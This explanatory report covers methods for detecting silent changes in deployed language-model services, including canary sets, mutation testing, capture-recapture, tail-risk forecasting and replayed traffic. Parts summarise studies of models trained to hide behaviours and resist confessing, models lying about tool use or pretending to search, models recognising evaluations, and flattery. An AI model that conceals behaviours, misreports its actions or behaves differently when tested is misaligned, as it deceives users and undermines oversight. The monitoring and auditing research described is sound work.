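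The operator runs the set many times against the unchanged copy to choose an alarm threshold, then runs it against each altered copy. Suppose the travel assistant's set has 100 single questions, four of them in French, and the assistant passes each one 90% of the time. An alarm at 16 or more failures gives a false alarm rate of 4%. If the seeded changes had the effects below, the detection rates would be:

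| Seeded change | Effect on the canary items | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized model | Every item's pass rate falls to 88% | 14% |
| System prompt without the non-stop rule | 30 items fall to 40% | over 99% |
| Conversation history dropped | None | 4% |
| Fault in 1% of requests | The affected answers always fail | 8% |
| Damage in French | The four French items fall to 30% | 16% |

The detection rate for dropped history equals the false alarm rate because each canary item is a single question, with no earlier conversation to drop. The detection rate for French is low partly because the other 96 items dilute the failures among the four French ones. A second alarm, triggered by three or more failures among those four, would catch the damage 65% of the time and add at most 0.4 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

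In practice, the operator would not know the effects and would have to estimate the detection rate by counting alarms. Fifty runs per class take 5,000 calls and give a measured rate of 16% a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

The five rates average 28%, but this is a poor estimate of the share of real changes the set would catch, because the classes may not be equally common. If 60% of real changes were system prompt edits like this one and each other class made up 10%, the set would catch about 64% of changes. If 60% were dropped history instead, it would catch about 16%. Nobody publishes how often providers make each kind of change, so the operator should report the rates separately.

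### Mutation testing

Programmers call this method mutation testing. As *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) explains, a tool makes altered copies of a program, called mutants, through small, systematic changes such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". A test kills a mutant if it detects the change, and a mutant that no test detects survives. The kill ratio is the share of mutants killed, and the survivors show which kinds of fault the tests miss.

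A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so one different answer is not enough to count as a kill. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, therefore counts a kill only if the verdict changes, the pass rate shifts by a large and statistically significant amount, or the distribution of outputs shifts significantly. The framework can remove an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool, swap the model or truncate the context, and it scores each of these classes of change separately.

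Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them and testers leave them out of the kill ratio. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is one of these if repeated trials on several scenarios show no significant difference. If those scenarios come from the canary set itself, the rule becomes circular. The travel assistant's lost history would count as harmless because the set missed it, and removing all such misses would raise the kill ratio to 100%.

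Bhardwaj also offers a guarantee. If a test suite kills a share τ of the mutants, then for a real change of size δ

P(detection) ≥ τ × (1 − exp(−δ/δ₀))

where δ₀ reflects the average effect of a single mutation. With τ at 80% and a change three times as large as δ₀, the bound is 76%. But it rests on the assumption that complex faults consist of simple ones like those seeded. A set of single questions might kill 80% of the mutants and still have no chance of catching a bug that appears only in resumed conversations, however serious the bug is.

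The experiments do not settle whether the guarantee holds in practice. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models, but for the mutation runs he reported tokens, costs and delays instead of kill ratios. The paper also reports the main detection rate of its recommended method as 86% in some places and 79% in another.

### Do artificial faults predict real ones?

Software researchers have argued for at least two decades about whether seeded faults resemble real ones. In 2005, Andrews concluded that mutants did, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) notes that tests can therefore look weaker on hand-planted faults than they are. An operator who invents seeded changes could underestimate a canary set in the same way, but could just as easily overestimate it by inventing crude changes.

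Later evidence mostly supported using mutants as substitutes for real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* used 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code they ran. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and concluded that mutation testing would have exposed gaps in the tests before those tests missed real high-priority faults.

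The main objection is that larger test suites usually catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two scores rise together even if mutants are a poor guide to which of two equally large suites is better. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Papadakis and colleagues found the correlation largely disappeared once they controlled for size.

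Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java programs. They found little evidence that size explained the correlation. The kill ratio was informative when the original code was presumably free of bugs and the tests only had to catch later changes. It does not apply when the tests must find bugs already in the code, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original.

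A canary set does the first of these jobs, since it takes the baseline as given and checks for later changes. The finding is therefore encouraging for operators who want to compare two canary sets, but changing one line of Java is very different from quantizing a model or losing a conversation.

For neural networks, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says it is unclear how closely mutants, which are versions with deliberately planted faults, resemble real faults. DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults before a network is trained, can plant 24 kinds, based on 793 real faults. However, it plants only one at a time, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that real faults can combine several. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a length limit on the same day as a new model and a higher effort setting. A canary set that could detect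 the length limit on its own might have missed it when combined with the other two changes.

### Seeded changes in language models

Chauvin and colleagues' TinyChange benchmark consists of seeded changes to model weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also tests one change elsewhere in the deployment path, the addition of hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak the model. It compares three detectors on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three small models, and none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. A single detection rate for "quantization" would therefore mislead an operator, who needs a rate for each model and level of precision.

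Detection can also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and an automated investigator that tries to find those behaviours. The investigator did better on models trained with synthetic documents than on those trained with demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess also made the behaviours harder to find.

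Sometimes a seeded change doesn't produce the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and beat an ordinary model by a clear margin. If a canary set detected exactly those seven, an operator who counted all 13 would report a detection rate of 54% instead of 100%. The operator should check each seeded change with prompts from outside the canary set, because a check with the set's own prompts would be circular again.

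Detection rates for each class can still hide defects that a test set misses. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment that planted seven classes of defect in an agent benchmark's automatic checks. The per-class summary looked better than the full results because one combination went undetected on all three targets. In that combination, a check suppressed its own error, so the test meant to catch the defect recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation.

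A canary scorer can miss a change if it skips answers it cannot read. Suppose an assistant scores 90% before a change makes 20 of its 100 answers unreadable. If 72 of the other 80 pass, the score is still 90%. An operator who tests the scorer with wrong answers but no unreadable ones won't discover this.

Operators can also seed changes that target a specific concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants faults related to a chosen concern, such as privacy, keeps those that existing tests miss, and writes new tests to catch them. From 10,795 units of Android code, it produced 9,095 mutants (versions of the code with planted faults) and 571 tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests in trials but considered only 36% relevant to privacy, so even targeted seeding needs human review.

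### Comparing the set's finds with users' finds

Seeded changes depend on the operator's imagination. Capture-recapture instead uses changes that really happened. Ecologists catch n₁ animals, tag and release them, then catch n₂ animals and count the n₁₂ that already have tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, if every animal is equally easy to catch, the tagged share of the second catch should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time. The total N is then

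N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose that in one year the canary set detects 12 changes to the travel assistant, user complaints reveal 10, and 6 changes are on both lists. The canary set detected 60% of the changes that complaints revealed. If it also detected 60% of all changes, the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different changes, so both methods would have missed the other 4.

The estimate is fragile because the counts are so small. It would be about 17 with seven shared changes and 24 with five. An operator can easily fail to match a complaint to an alarm, because users report symptoms and several faults can overlap, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. Each missed match lowers n₁₂ and raises the estimate.

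A more serious problem is that some changes are easier to find than others. Large changes trigger canary alarms and also annoy users. The same counts of 12, 10 and 6 could come from this population:

| | All changes | Found by the set | Found by users | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Small changes | 35 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The formula still gives 20, but the true total is 40, so both channels missed 24 changes rather than the 4 the formula implies. The large changes inflate the overlap, which makes both channels look more thorough than they are. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) describes the cause as a sample biased towards individuals with a high probability of capture.

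The overlap also grows if detecting a change through one channel makes detection through the other more likely. If an operator announces each canary alarm, users will send more complaints about that change, and the estimate will fall. The estimate may be too high if the channels detect different kinds of changes. A one-letter test of the API mainly finds changes to the model, while users of the app also report changes to the product, so the overlap may be small. The two errors could cancel out, but an operator can't tell from three counts whether they have.

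Using more channels improves the estimate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models by whether they allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find, testers to differ in skill, or both. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and a model that allows both differences predicts 24 in total. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. An operator with two channels could reach four by adding the provider's changelog and a second team's tests. If there are only two channels and both are more likely to catch large changes, the result is safer to read as a rough minimum.

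### What 300 clean draws prove

An operator who has found no failures can still estimate an upper bound on how common they are. If a share p of requests fail, the probability that n random requests contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to the statistician Hanley (1983) and recommends it to surgeons. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, Cook (2010) applies it to proofreading. If 20 pages contain no typos, then probably fewer than 15% of pages contain one.

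If 300 requests drawn at random from the travel assistant's traffic all get good answers, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take three million randomly drawn requests, all with good answers. These bounds assume that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only half, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

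Passing 300 hand-picked canary items gives no such bound, because the items have no known relation to traffic. A random sample would probably include a common failure, since every request has the same chance of selection. In the earlier example, visas made up 9% of the travel assistant's requests but had no canary items, so the assistant could fail every visa question and still pass all 300 items. Running one item 300 times bounds the failure rate only for that item.

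Request-level faults are an exception because they occur regardless of a prompt's content. If 300 canary runs reach servers independently and none shows a fault, the operator can put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of visible faults, even though the prompts are hand-picked.

The bound leaves out anything the operator knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using earlier evidence is better than being deliberately conservative, because an exaggerated risk can lead to bad decisions later. For example, an operator who also counted 1,000 clean requests from before a suspected change would get a bound of 3/1,300, or 0.23%. But this assumes that the system still behaves as it did before, which is what a canary set is supposed to check, so only the 300 new requests should count.

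### Residual risk after failures appear

The rule of three no longer applies once a failure has turned up. A related question in fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, is how likely the next input is to expose a vulnerability after n inputs have exposed none. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this probability residual risk.

*STADS* bounds this risk by the probability that the next input reveals any new behaviour, such as a new path through the program. The bound holds if every undiscovered vulnerability involves a behaviour that testers have not yet seen. The Good–Turing formula estimates the probability of new behaviour, whether or not testers have already found other faults.

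An operator can treat kinds of failure as the behaviours. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 random requests and find 30 kinds of failure, five of them only once. New kinds should then appear in about 5/10,000, or 0.05%, of requests. To estimate the total failure rate, the operator has to add the rate of the known kinds.

The time since the last discovery is an unreliable basis for estimating the chance that the next request will reveal a new kind of failure. After 2,000 requests without one, the estimate would be 1/2,000. *STADS* found that this figure could change by orders of magnitude within seconds, because each discovery resets the count. For the same reason, months without a new failure in a canary set are weak evidence of low risk.

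### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test would probably miss. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer shows a chosen behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query can have a p of 0.1% even if its first hundred answers are all harmless.

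The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the method fits a line to these ten scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the line puts p at 0.01% for the riskiest of 100 queries and 0.1% for the riskiest of 1,000. The natural logarithm of p goes from −9.2 to −6.9, so its magnitude shrinks by a quarter. Because the line is straight, the magnitude shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries increases tenfold. The forecast is then 0.56% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2.1% for the riskiest of 100,000.

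Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models with queries written by another model. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report 86% for misuse forecasts that use 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

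Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on hand-made stand-ins for risk and measure harmful answers more directly. They first show that testing only one answer per request can mislead. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely tokens, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

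Sampling that much takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

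They also used extreme-value theory to forecast from one group of queries to another, and reported accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm. This supports the approach of Jones and colleagues, though the experiments measured risk differently and used small open models. In the same experiments, harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so one fixed wording is a poor guide to a whole kind of request.

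Customers of commercial models cannot alter activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and gives more of the budget to partial answers that seem headed for the rare event. However, this method also requires access to the model's internal signals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that does not need such access, and uses it to estimate the probability of answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources for ten open models and two frontier ones.

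All these forecasts cover only behaviours that someone has named in advance. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Hand-picked canary items violate that assumption from the start. If users begin asking about visas, or the provider updates the model, an operator has to measure the probabilities again before extrapolating.

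### Changes nobody seeds, samples or reports

Suppose an update makes the travel assistant leave out the cheapest flight whenever a customer returns after an hour of inactivity. The flights it offers are still real and non-stop, so customers are satisfied and don't complain.

An operator will not seed a change they have not thought of. Such changes add nothing to any of the three counts in the capture-recapture table, so the estimate stays at 20 however many there are.

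Random sampling from traffic would pick up the affected conversations, but the operator could still miss the failures. If the operator replays the conversations without the pause, the assistant will answer correctly. If reviewers read the original answers but check only whether the flights exist and are non-stop, they will count every answer as a success. The rule of three would then bound the failure rate at 1% after 300 conversations, even if the assistant had overcharged a fifth of its customers.

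## Reducing the gaps: refreshed samples, the real deployment path and users' reports

An operator can make the canary set more likely to cover changes that nobody has imagined. The most direct way is to take some of the items from what users are asking now.

### A fixed core and a rotating part

A split set has a core of items that never change and a second part that the operator regularly redraws at random from recent traffic. The core lets the operator compare results over years, and the rotating part adds new topics as users raise them. Suppose the travel assistant's set has 60 core items and 40 that the operator replaces every month. A kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic has a 67% chance of being missing from one month's 40 items, but less than a 1% chance of being missing from all 480 drawn in a year.

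New items can also change the score when the system has not changed. To separate the two effects, the operator runs the old and new items side by side for an overlap period. If S(old) and S(new) are the pass rates on the two lists, then

S(new, March) − S(old, February) = [S(new, March) − S(old, March)] + [S(old, March) − S(old, February)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the items, and the second is the effect of changes in the system. Suppose the system scores 92% on the old items in February and 91% in March, but 84% on the new items in March. Seven points of the eight-point fall come from the items and one from the system (or from chance).

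The overlap requires extra runs, and its estimate is imprecise. If the operator runs each of the 40 shared items ten times, the seven-point figure has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Linking twelve monthly lists this way accumulates an error of about 8 points, enough to hide a serious decline over the year. The core doesn't accumulate this error because its items stay the same.

New items also need correct reference answers. If an expert spends ten minutes on each, 40 new items a month take nearly seven hours. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of good reference answers as a barrier to monitoring, along with the difficulty of detecting drift and of setting baselines and alarm thresholds. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, compiles problems from three workshops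 and 87 papers but does not test solutions. It lists only open questions about how often to re-evaluate a system, including whether to do so on a fixed schedule or after particular events. A split set can do both, with a monthly redraw and an extra one after an event such as the launch of a visa service.

OpenAI changed its test items for a different reason. Its models were scoring close to the maximum. The safety report for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes earlier models' scores on the harder replacement tests, so readers can compare the models on the same items.

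### Replaying real conversations

The largest published test of items drawn from traffic also comes from OpenAI. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model counts how often the answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, OpenAI checks these predicted rates by running the same grading model on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

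The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would have been either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method with a fixed set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the 13 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The sample is small, but it suggests that ordinary traffic can reveal changes that a set of difficult prompts misses.

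A forecast that needs no replays, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was about as accurate overall for GPT-5.4. The replays came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They were therefore most useful where rates had changed more, although an operator can't know in advance which categories those are. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts before looking at the production results, but they had updated their software after GPT-5.4's release.

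Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A faithful replay should have matched the production rates, but several rates were far off. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the replays used different sampling software from ChatGPT's.

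An operator who replays conversations to look for drift should run the same check first. If last week's conversations get noticeably different answers from a system that has not changed, the replay itself is causing the difference, which the operator would otherwise mistake for drift.

The sample should also be recent. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, then found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

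Another advantage of real conversations over written test items is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It correctly labelled 99% to 100% of the traditional evaluations.

### What privacy leaves out

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, after software had removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The sample also left out Temporary Chats, business and API customers, OpenAI's own staff, and every conversation with an attached file. A fault that occurs only when a file is attached could not appear in such a sample, whatever its size. People who refuse to share their conversations may also ask about different things, such as their health.

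Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity in incident reports could help someone identify a user. The risk is greater for a small company than for OpenAI, because a request for three wheelchair seats from Oslo to Lima may have come from only one customer. The company can rewrite such requests, but this may remove the detail that would have triggered a fault.

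Sample size also limits OpenAI's method, which the company does not expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also generates only one new answer per conversation, so it does not show how the user would have responded to it.

Companies without logs can start with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that the LENS study used. In the technical paper's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. But WildChat's short chats contain little work by agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger on six kinds of misbehaviour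 linked to agents than on the others.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A random sample contains few rare combinations, such as a long French conversation that uses tools. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, covers them deliberately. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight possible combinations, but four items are enough to include every pair of levels:

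| Item | Language | Length | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | short | off |
| 2 | English | long | on |
| 3 | French | short | on |
| 4 | French | long | off |

Such a table is a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines it by its number of rows N, number of factors k, number of levels per factor v, and strength t. For any t of the k factors, each of the vᵗ combinations of their levels must appear in at least one row. The table above has N = 4, k = 3, v = 2 and t = 2.

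A more realistic canary set might vary language, length, number of turns, tools, effort and platform, with four levels each:

| What the set should cover | Number | Minimum items |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 15 × 4² = 240 | 16 |
| Every triple of levels | 20 × 4³ = 1,280 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 4⁶ = 4,096 | 4,096 |

There are 15 ways to choose two of the six factors and 20 ways to choose three. Each item therefore contains 20 triples, so 50 items can cover at most 1,000 of the 1,280. Fifty items chosen at random would cover only about 700, because many triples would repeat. Sixty-four carefully chosen items can cover all 1,280 exactly once. For pairs, the lower bound is 16 items, but a complete set needs a few more. Finding the smallest complete set is a hard computational problem in general, but free software from NIST produces good ones and can exclude impossible combinations,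 such as tool use on a platform without tools.

The case for covering only pairs or triples of factors rests on studies of past software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, research between 1999 and 2004 showed that one or two factors caused most failures and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A NIST bulletin (2016) reports that no known failure had involved more than six. LogiGear Magazine cites estimates that testing pairs alone would find between 50% and 97% of faults, and describes a medical-device error that needed four conditions at once. NIST warns that even strong coverage does not guarantee finding every defect.

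These studies examined conventional software, in which a bad combination usually fails every time. A language model may fail on it in only 30% of runs. Each item would then need nine runs for a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so the 64-item set would need 576 runs instead of 64. The method also covers only the factors on the operator's list. The idle-session bug in Claude Code depended on a long pause, further turns and a display setting, so an array without a column for idle time would have missed it. An array also doesn't provide the correct answers. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) discusses using formal models of the software to work out the expected results, but this is rarely possible for open-ended answers.

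### Testing where the users are

The failed forecast of calculator hacking shows that a test can give wrong results when it uses different software from the product. Canary items should therefore go through the same app or website that users have, with its default settings. Some test accounts should have a long history, since ChatGPT's memory made its flattery worse in some cases. The accounts should also cover the main regions and both free and paid plans.

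If the operator also sends the core through the API, the two scores help to locate a change:

| API score | Product score | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, or servers that both paths use |
| Steady | Falls | The product's system prompt, defaults or handling of history |
| Falls | Steady | The API's own servers, settings or gateway |

This diagnosis takes many calls when the changes are small. Showing that performance fell further on one path than on the other takes about four times as many calls in total as detecting a fall of the same size on a single path, because both paths must be tested and the comparison is noisier.

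If a router ties each account to one server, and 1% of servers are faulty, an operator needs to test from 299 accounts for a 95% chance of reaching at least one faulty server. Few companies could maintain that many test accounts, but their customers already have accounts. A simple program can check every live answer for unexpected characters or broken code, whichever server produced it. At a million requests a day, even a fault affecting 0.0004% of answers would produce about four bad ones daily. However, the program can only find symptoms that its author has listed.

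Customers usually can't choose the hardware, but they can record everything they know about each request, including the account, region, product version, settings and time. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle with logs scattered across separate systems. If the travel company's app logs the effort setting and its gateway logs the region, but the two logs don't share a request number, nobody can check whether failures occur mainly with one setting in one region.

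Testing the real product is riskier if the assistant can act, because a canary item that asks for a flight might lead it to buy a ticket. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with OpenAI's programming agents, so they had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI staff. A judging model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had little information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. However, GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed.

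### Keeping false alarms manageable

Scoring new topics, combinations, accounts and regions separately means more checks, and so more false alarms. With 50 independent checks a day and a false alarm rate of 5% each, an operator can expect an average of 2.5 false alarms a day and at least one on 92% of days, so staff would soon stop investigating alarms.

As with the twenty scores considered earlier, the simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each check. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of checks, and it works even if the checks are not independent. With 50 checks, each gets a rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, and the chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations in one of them falls from 91% to 46%. Restoring the 91% chance would take about 2.2 times as many runs for every check.

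Repeating only the checks that raise an alarm takes far fewer runs. If the operator keeps the 5% threshold for the first test and repeats any check that crosses it with fresh runs at a 2% threshold, a false alarm must pass both tests. This happens 0.1% of the time, the same rate as with Bonferroni. The chance of detecting the three-standard-deviation shift is 76%, compared with 46% under Bonferroni, and when nothing has changed the repeats add only 5% to the number of runs. However, the fault must still be present during the second test, and a routing problem that peaks for an hour may be over by then.

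### What complaints measure

Users' reports come from every combination of settings and every server, and cost the operator almost nothing. They helped expose GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's serving faults and the changes in Claude Code.

Ordinary frustration can also help locate problems. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. These conversations are therefore a good place to search for violations, but their number is a poor measure of how common violations are. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 98% of those with worsening moods would still contain none.

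Complaints can also increase when the system has not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and choose the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The analysis kept only votes between models with fixed versions, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total on average, and for the same pair of models their share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

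Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. Harder questions don't fully explain the trend, which fell only to 1.63 points after adjustment for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and was still 1.30 on easy English prompts. A change in who voted can't explain it either, because returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher on their first vote the later they arrived.

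The evidence that voters became harsher is strong, but the evidence about why is weaker. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly with time, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The prompts may also have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels miss, and the records contain no prompt text to check this. The size of the trend is also uncertain, because a typical vote came from a pair of models that visitors had compared for only about two months. The few pairs with at least six months of votes showed a smaller rise of 1.10 points a month. Nobody knows whether the trend continued after August 2024.

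Even at 1.10 points a month, an unchanged assistant's rejection rate would rise by 6.6 points in half a year. An operator who relied on ratings would look for a fault that does not exist, or miss a real improvement. Rejections can also jump suddenly without a fault. When GPT-4o first appeared on the site in May 2024, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 5 points.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined 18 unchanged models that had received many votes and found that rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. They used votes on other unchanged pairs to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. After they subtracted that estimate, the average rise was only 0.19 points. This correction needs something that stays the same while people's standards change, which is a strong argument for keeping a fixed core.

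Saved answers can help detect changes in human raters as well as in a judging model. The travel company can mix the assistant's original answers to its core prompts with new answers to the same prompts, without telling raters which are which. It can then compare the rejection rates for the two sets. This works only for prompts whose right answers have not changed.

Asking raters which of two answers is better also reduces the problem. Among Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

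Specific complaints are more useful than ratings. Rising standards might explain why someone calls an answer lazy, but not why they report Thai characters in an English sentence. Surveys are a poor way to collect such details. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. When a complaint describes a symptom, the operator can run the reported prompt repeatedly and, if the fault is real, add it to a list of known failures. This list should be separate from the random sample, because adding reported failures to the sample would make it less representative of traffic.

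Higher standards still matter to the business. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out, a measure of current satisfaction should fall if users' needs have grown. The travel assistant may keep scoring 90% on its core but lose customers to a competitor that scores 95%.
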